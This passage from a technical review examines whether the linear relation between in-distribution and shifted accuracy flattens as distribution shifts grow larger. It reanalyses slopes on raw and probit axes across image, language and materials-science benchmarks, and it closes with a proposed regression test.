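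The points also fit the line better as the scale rises. On probit axes, R² rises from 0.32 at a scale of 0 to 0.62 at a scale of 2.5. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the vertical spread to the horizontal spread. Between these two scales, the correlation grows by a factor of 1.4 and the vertical spread by a factor of 1.3, so much of the increase in the probit slope comes from the stronger correlation.

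Using accuracy on the unshifted generated images as the horizontal axis isolates the effect of the scale. As the scale increases, the raw slope rises from 1 to 1.89. The probit slope stays close to 1, but the line moves down, reaching a probit intercept of about −0.63 at the strongest scale. With a probit slope of 1 and this intercept, the conversion formula gives a raw slope of 1.9 for a model at 91% accuracy, so the lower intercept accounts for the whole increase.

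The tables round accuracies to whole percentages, and the 16 models' accuracies on the unshifted generated images range only from 87% to 93%. Rounding errors in those accuracies should lower the slopes in the last two columns by about 4%. The weakest model strongly influences the fits, but the probit slopes stay between about 0.9 and 1.1 without it.

The recalculated probit slopes neither support premise 3 over this range nor show real steepening. Under the image-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, each increase in scale makes all the images harder by roughly the same amount.

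This range may be too mild to test severe extrapolation, since the 16 models still average 76% at the strongest scale. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that generated images introduce their own biases. For the cartoon style, many failures occur suddenly at a scale of 1.5. The researchers suggest that models may be choosing "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, part of the drop comes from an ambiguous label.

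The ranking of architectures also changes with shift scale in this benchmark. Under the painting shift, a standard vision transformer loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales but more at high scales.

### Losing right answers and gaining new ones

A simple calculation shows how stronger corruption could flatten the raw line. Suppose every model loses a share p of its right answers and corrects a share q of its wrong ones. Then

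shifted accuracy = (1 − p) × original accuracy + q × (1 − original accuracy)

and the raw slope is 1 − p − q. If p and q both grow with severity, the line flattens steadily.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in models that answer questions about images, stronger corruption does more damage to answers that were originally right, while some originally wrong answers move towards the right one. The paper interprets these improvements as a sign of instability, not robustness.

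The calculation requires p and q to be the same for every model, but they appear to differ between models on the generated images. Between scales 0 and 2.5, ResNet-18's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, a net loss of 20% of its correct answers, while the largest DeiT3 model's falls from 92% to 81%, a net loss of 12%. The raw line gets steeper because the stronger model loses a smaller share of its correct answers.

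### Corruptions that are new to web-trained models

A higher severity level does not necessarily take a model further outside its training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web collections such as LAION, because blurred, noisy and compressed images occur on the web.

The LAION-C benchmark uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One replaces tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour, and another redraws the image as short, bent vertical lines. The other four add digital glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The Fréchet distance from LAION, measured with CLIP features, is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

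Each distortion has five levels. The researchers tested a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION, then fine-tuned it on about 336,000 images with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy on three distortions before and after fine-tuning. The task has 16 broad classes, so chance accuracy is about 6%.

| Level | Mosaic, before / after (%) | Vertical lines, before / after (%) | Checkerboard, before / after (%) |
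|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 / 96.3 | 79.9 / 95.9 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| 2 | 71.9 / 93.0 | 70.1 / 94.9 | 98.4 / 99.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 / 88.7 | 50.8 / 94.1 | 95.1 / 98.8 |
| 4 | 14.3 / 69.6 | 36.1 / 92.4 | 90.7 / 98.5 |
| 5 | 14.7 / 47.7 | 19.4 / 90.0 | 56.6 / 92.5 |

Fine-tuning brings the distortions inside the training support without changing the test images. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rises from 19.4% to 90.0%, so most of the original loss came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. The researchers point out that the fine-tuned model may use cues that people would not. The strongest mosaics remain difficult after fine-tuning, probably because they destroy more of the image.

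These results follow a single model, but *LAION-C* also lists the accuracy of 16 classifiers on ImageNet and on the distorted images, averaged over all distortions and levels. Accuracy ranges from 77% to 90% on ImageNet and from 19% to 68% on the distorted images. A line fitted to these figures has a probit slope of about 2.4 and an R² of 0.93, so differences in ImageNet accuracy correspond to much larger differences in accuracy on the distorted images.

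Pooling different kinds of models explains part of this steepness. The six models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set have a probit slope of about 1.5, while the ten trained on more data have a slope of about 2.9. The axes also measure different tasks, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the distorted images have 16. The vision transformer in the table scores 88.6% on ImageNet but 99.8% on undistorted images in the 16-class task. The slope could be very different if the horizontal axis showed accuracy on those undistorted 16-class images. Even so, the line is not flat on this benchmark, which was designed to force extrapolation.

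A slope for each level would be harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the levels to range from near-perfect accuracy to chance. All models score close together at both extremes, so the raw slope is likely to be highest in between. The raw slope follows the same pattern if a shift lowers the accuracy line but leaves its probit slope at 1. The next table shows this for two models that start at 80% and 95% accuracy, ignoring the floor set by chance.

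| Probit intercept | 80% model after the shift | 95% model after the shift | Raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 |
| −1 | 43.7% | 74.0% | 2.0 |
| −2 | 12.3% | 36.1% | 1.6 |
| −3 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1 |

The generated images of Dünkel and colleagues cover only the first part of this range, where the raw slope rises. In an experiment where the intercept went from −1 to −4, the raw line would flatten steadily even though the probit slope stayed constant.

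## Slope and shift size compared across different kinds of shift

The same kind of natural shift rarely occurs in several sizes, so researchers usually have to compare different kinds, such as a change of lighting and a change of background, to find out whether larger shifts have flatter accuracy lines. A difference in slope could then come from the size of the shift or from its kind.

### Lighting, backgrounds and drawings

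In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) plotted slope against average accuracy drop for 23 shifts. They created the shifts with ImageNet\*, a tool that generates ImageNet-like pictures with a requested change, such as a different background, lighting, colour or art style.

The tool learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's own photographs and uses it to prompt an image generator, because ordinary class names can introduce unwanted shifts. Given an ordinary prompt for a plate in the grass, the generator nearly always produced empty plates, and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right. With the learned word, the plates usually held food, as they do in ImageNet. The classifier then got 90% right with no shift applied, 75% in the grass and 6% when the plates were empty. Most of the original failure therefore came from the missing food, and the original "in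 the grass" shift was much larger than a change of background alone.

For each shift, Vendrow and colleagues plotted many models' accuracies on the changed pictures against their accuracies on unchanged generated pictures. The shifts "in the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average, but the line for "in the water" was steeper. In general, lighting changes had the lowest slopes, background changes had higher ones, and changes to colour and other attributes were in between.

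These slopes are for raw accuracy, but the contrast between water and studio lighting would probably remain on probit axes. If two shifts cause the same average drop in the same models, the one with the higher raw slope will usually have the higher probit slope too. For example, if two models start at 80% and 90% and lose 10 points on average, a raw slope of 1.2 puts them at 69% and 81%, and a raw slope of 0.6 puts them at 72% and 78%. The corresponding probit slopes are 0.87 and 0.43.

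Extrapolation doesn't obviously explain the contrast either. Studio photographs of household objects are common, so ImageNet probably contains more of them than photographs of the same objects in water. If so, the shift with the flatter line is the one better represented in ImageNet.

The choice between raw and probit axes matters more for a trend across all 23 shifts. Lowering the line can by itself raise the raw slope, so raw slopes could stay level as the accuracy drop grows even if probit slopes fall.

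Pencil sketches and embroidery are so far from the other shifts in both drop and slope that Vendrow and colleagues plot them separately. A trend fitted to all 23 shifts would depend heavily on these two. For example, if 21 shifts had drops averaging about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and two had drops of 40, those two would account for about 80% of the variation in drop size. Oil painting, the third art style, is among the other 21, so a non-photographic style alone doesn't make a shift an outlier.

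The shifts also test partly different classes, because an automatic filter kept 93% of the unchanged pictures but only 33% of the embroideries, and accuracy covers only classes with at least five pictures left. Within each shift, the drop and the slope still compare the same classes before and after.

### Probit slopes for different corruptions

*Models Out Of Line*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, gives probit slopes for several kinds of shift. They tested CIFAR-10 networks after *pruning*, which removes some of a network's weights. The table compares traditional pruning with two "lottery ticket" methods, one that resets the surviving weights to earlier values and one that selects a subnetwork from the untrained network. Each value is an average over three architectures.

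| Shift | Slope, traditional | R², traditional | Slope, reset weights | Slope, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pixelation | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| Defocus blur | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −1.16 |

With traditional pruning, blur and noise have the same slope, but for different reasons. Dividing a slope by the square root of R² gives the ratio of the vertical spread to the horizontal spread. For blur, this ratio is about 0.8, so the shift brings the models' accuracies closer together, as expected from a flatter line. For noise, it is about 1.4, so the accuracies spread further apart, and the slope is low because the points scatter around the line. These ratios are rough because the slopes and R² values are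 averages.

The slope for Gaussian noise ranges from 0.55 to −1.16 depending on the pruning method. The noisy images are the same in each case, so no measure of distance between the two datasets can explain the difference. To compare shifts by slope, researchers need to test the same models on all of them.

### Patterns across 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel and colleagues found that a plot's pattern depended mostly on which collection its datasets came from. The table lists their descriptions and the number of pairs in each collection.

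| Collection | Pairs | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO (simulated car interiors) | 90 | vertical |
| DomainNet (objects in six visual styles) | 30 | clear relation |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | clear relation |
| PACS (four visual styles) | 12 | clear relation or vertical |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 12 | clear relation or vertical |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps at four places) | 12 | horizontal or scattered |
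| WILDS: satellite, wildlife and cell images | 3 | clear relation |
| WILDS: Camelyon17 | 1 | vertical |

By this count, roughly 45 to 69 of the 172 pairs (26% to 40%) had a clear relation, 91 to 115 were vertical, and 12 were horizontal or scattered. Excluding SVIRO raises the share with a clear relation to between 55% and 84%.

A clear relation can still be nearly flat. Teney and colleagues give the shift from infographics to quick drawings as an example of a horizontal line. Both domains come from DomainNet, and Wenzel and colleagues describe every pair of domains in that dataset as having a clear relation.

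They did not compute a distance between datasets. As a measure of difficulty they used the share of accuracy lost:

difficulty = (in-distribution accuracy − shifted accuracy) / in-distribution accuracy

The rank correlation between in-distribution and shifted error was largely independent of this measure. Rank correlation measures how closely the two errors go together and doesn't depend on the slope, so a difficult shift could still have a flatter line.

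Their published averages for nine architectures allow a rough check of the slope. The next table gives slopes calculated across the nine from each architecture's mean accuracy over all pairs in a collection.

| Collection | Average drop (points) | Raw slope | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| iWildCam | 2.4 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 6.8 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
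| Camelyon17 | 13.8 | 3.16 | 0.83 |
| SVIRO | 21.6 | 1.80 | 0.37 |
| VLCS | 22.3 | 1.67 | 0.94 |
| Office-Home | 23.4 | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| DomainNet | 37.2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| PACS | 38.5 | 1.89 | 0.65 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.1 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

The correlation between the drop and the probit slope is about −0.43. This is in the direction that premise 3 predicts, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which with ten collections would require a correlation beyond about −0.63. Without SVIRO, where the models have near-maximum accuracy in-distribution, the correlation is −0.58, which is still not significant. For raw slopes, the correlation is close to zero.

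SVIRO, VLCS and Office-Home have almost the same average drop, but their probit slopes are 0.37, 0.94 and 1.18. If slope does vary with the size of the drop, the kind of shift matters at least as much for these three datasets.

A collection's average slope also can't show that the line is steep for each pair in it. Averaging over Terra Incognita's 12 pairs gives a probit slope of 0.76, but the separate plots are flat or shapeless.

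### New sources of text for question answering

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the source of the text and kept the task and data collection almost fixed. They tested more than 100 models built for SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They built four new test sets by the original procedure, one each from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

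The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a correct answer. It runs from 0 to 100, so it can go on a probit axis like accuracy.

| Source of the text | Average drop (points) | Raw slope | Probit slope | Probit R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
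| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The raw slope rises with the drop, while the probit slope shows no clear trend and is highest for the largest drop. With the stricter exact-match score, the probit slopes are 0.82, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.94, so the result doesn't depend on how F1 gives partial credit. Four test sets are too few to rule out a weak trend, but the largest drop is more than ten times the smallest and clearly did not flatten the line.

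Human scores fell by only 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so the questions had not simply become much harder or more ambiguous.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues also tested whether a changed mixture of familiar questions could explain the drops. As in the wildlife reserve example, they measured each model's score on each type of answer in the original data, then reweighted those scores to match the new test set. For Reddit, this predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14. Reweighting by the difference in grammar between question and answer predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and by the kind of reasoning needed, almost none.

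The Reddit shift therefore involves more than a change in how often these categories occur. It might still be in-support, because some other feature of the text could have changed in frequency. If it does require extrapolation, the probit line is still steep.

Adding misleading sentences to the passages, by contrast, scattered the models more widely around the line without flattening it. For each question, an attacker tried up to five altered passages and kept the one on which the model scored lowest. The probit slope was 0.99, but R² fell to 0.82.

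### Language datasets chosen for being dissimilar

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of datasets separately from the models' scores. They used a language model called SimCSE to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged these over each dataset, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. For each of five tasks, they then chose one training dataset and three shifted ones, favouring shifted datasets that were dissimilar to the training data and caused large drops in the models' scores.

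They varied the size of the models, the length of training, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable weights. The plots had several shapes:

- On sentiment analysis, finding names in text and most of toxic-comment detection, the points followed a rising line.
- On question answering, shifted scores rose slowly up to a turning point and quickly after it.
- On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the plots were mainly V-shaped.
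- On AdvCivil, a set of toxic and harmless comments altered to fool a classifier, the relation was negative.

They attribute the slow and falling stretches to models that first learn misleading cues, such as the number of words two sentences share, and learn the task itself later.

Yuan and colleagues describe the rising lines as shallower than the diagonal but give no slopes. Their scores for a single trained model per task allow an estimate. If a line starts at chance on both axes and passes through that model, then

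raw slope = (shifted score − chance) / (in-distribution score − chance)

Chance is 33.3% for sentiment, 50% for toxicity and about 0 for finding names. The table uses these chance levels for the eight datasets that had rising lines.

| Task | Shifted data | Similarity to training data (%) | Shifted score | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 57.3 | 47.4 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | Film reviews (SST) | 33.7 | 75.2 | 0.73 |
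| Sentiment | Tweets (SemEval) | 24.7 | 49.9 | 0.29 |
| Toxicity | Implicit Hate | 69.1 | 63.8 | 0.37 |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | 62.1 | 68.8 | 0.51 |
| Names | News (CoNLL) | 73.8 | 69.1 | 0.86 |
| Names | Social media (WNUT) | 45.7 | 45.5 | 0.57 |
| Names | Legal texts (E-NER) | 42.3 | 48.0 | 0.60 |

For names, the most similar dataset has the steepest line, as premise 3 predicts. For sentiment, the most similar dataset has the flattest line, and for toxicity, the less similar of the two datasets has the steeper line. Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation between similarity and slope is 0.14. The estimates are crude and the tasks use different scores, but there is no sign of a common trend.

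AdvCivil shows an even clearer mismatch between shift size and slope. Its similarity to the training data is 95.2%, the highest of any shifted dataset in the benchmark, yet its line slopes downwards. Its comments were altered with typos and distracting sentences, which leave the subject mostly unchanged. These changes therefore barely lower SimCSE similarity, even though they can produce text that a classifier hasn't learned to handle.

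The V-shaped plots may partly reflect weaker models scoring near chance. On ANLI, a test set written to fool models, T5-large scored 36.2%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. The larger T5-3B was only 1.2 points better on the original data (90.6% against 89.4%) but scored 46.0% on ANLI. In a plot that stopped at T5-large, progress on the original data would not appear to carry over to ANLI. With T5-3B included, the line turns sharply upwards.

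The turning points on question answering also show how much the choice of models matters. Yuan and colleagues trained on SQuAD, the dataset used by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, but included barely trained models as well as accurate ones. Public leaderboards seldom include such weak models, so plots of leaderboard submissions could miss the slow stretch entirely.

### New elements and crystal structures

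In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of whether apparently unfamiliar data require extrapolation, using three materials databases. The main task was to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. In each test they removed a whole group of materials from the training data, such as every material containing magnesium or every one with a particular crystal symmetry.

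Most of these tests turned out to be easy. When they removed one element at a time from one database, the best model's predictions had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. A simpler model made of decision trees managed this in 68%. (This R² scores the predictions, as in Schott and colleagues' study.)

To find out why, Li and colleagues drew each model's internal representation of the materials as a two-dimensional map. They counted a test material as inside the training domain if enough training materials were near it on the map. When the training data contained no magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds were inside. When the model trained only on materials with fewer than five elements, 92% of the materials with five or more were inside. But when the training data contained no oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds were outside. R² was close to 0 for those compounds and above 0.9 for the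 few inside.

More training data had opposite effects in the two cases:

| Materials left out of training | Position on the map | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more elements | mostly inside | error falls steadily |
| Containing fluorine | mostly outside | error rises between 100 and 100,000 examples |
| Containing hydrogen (largest database) | mostly outside | error rises fivefold between 10,000 and 1 million examples |

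In all three cases, error on ordinary test materials fell as the training set grew. On a plot of shifted error against in-distribution error, with one point per training-set size, the line would rise in the first case and fall in the hydrogen case. This contrast supports premises 1 and 2 more strongly than anything in the image or language comparisons, although the hydrogen line slopes downward instead of going flat.

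The ranking of the models is consistent with this. The models handled the removal of crystal structures well, and their ranking there closely followed their in-distribution performance. On compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the random forest came first or second, although it was the least accurate of the five models in-distribution. This is weak evidence about a slope because it comes from only five models.

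The map is an imperfect measure of support because reducing a representation to two dimensions can make points look closer to the training data than they are, as Balestriero and colleagues showed for the corners of a cube. The representation also often comes from the model under test, so a point may fall outside the domain partly because of how that model processes an element.

The extra error was also largely systematic. On hydrogen compounds, the best model's estimates were consistently too high but still correlated with the true values at 0.7. For oxygen, the correlation was 0.9. Li and colleagues note that simple linear corrections can remove such biases. Larger training sets may therefore have harmed the models' absolute estimates more than their ability to rank materials.

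### A direct regression of slope on distance

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have regressed the slope on an independently measured distance across many kinds of shift. The benchmark of generated images by Dünkel and colleagues comes close, but it varies the strength of one shift at a time and measures shift size by the generator's setting.

A direct test would start with a fixed set of models, all trained from scratch on the same data and covering a wide range of accuracies. Researchers would run every model on every shift and fit each line on probit axes, leaving out shifts that push many models close to chance. They would measure distance with a separate network, so that the measure did not depend on the accuracies. They would also decide beforehand which shifts were out-of-support, then fit

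slope = a + b × distance + c × outside + d × distance × outside

where *outside* is 1 for an out-of-support shift and 0 otherwise. Premise 1 predicts that the fitted slope stays high when *outside* is 0. Premise 2 predicts a lower slope for out-of-support shifts than for in-support shifts at the same distance. Premise 3 predicts that the slope falls with distance, so b should be negative for in-support shifts and b + d for out-of-support ones. If the line flattened suddenly at the edge of the support, c would be negative while b and d stayed near zero.

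The regression can separate the effect of distance from the effect of support only if the two do not always change together, so it would need both large in-support shifts and small out-of-support ones. It would also need several shifts of each kind, so that a difference between lighting and backgrounds is not mistaken for an effect of distance.

The number of shifts matters more than the number of models. If the true correlation between slope and distance were −0.43, the value calculated above for the ten collections, a study would need about 40 shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most comparisons so far have included far fewer.

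The networks trained by Wenzel and colleagues could be used for a first version of this comparison. Of their 172 dataset pairs, 168 have a counterpart in the opposite direction, such as sketches to photographs and photographs to sketches. The Fréchet distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain any difference between the two slopes. Nearest-neighbour distance can differ with direction, because every photograph might resemble some sketch while many sketches resemble no photograph. Comparing the two directions would show how much of the variation in slope a symmetric distance cannot explain.
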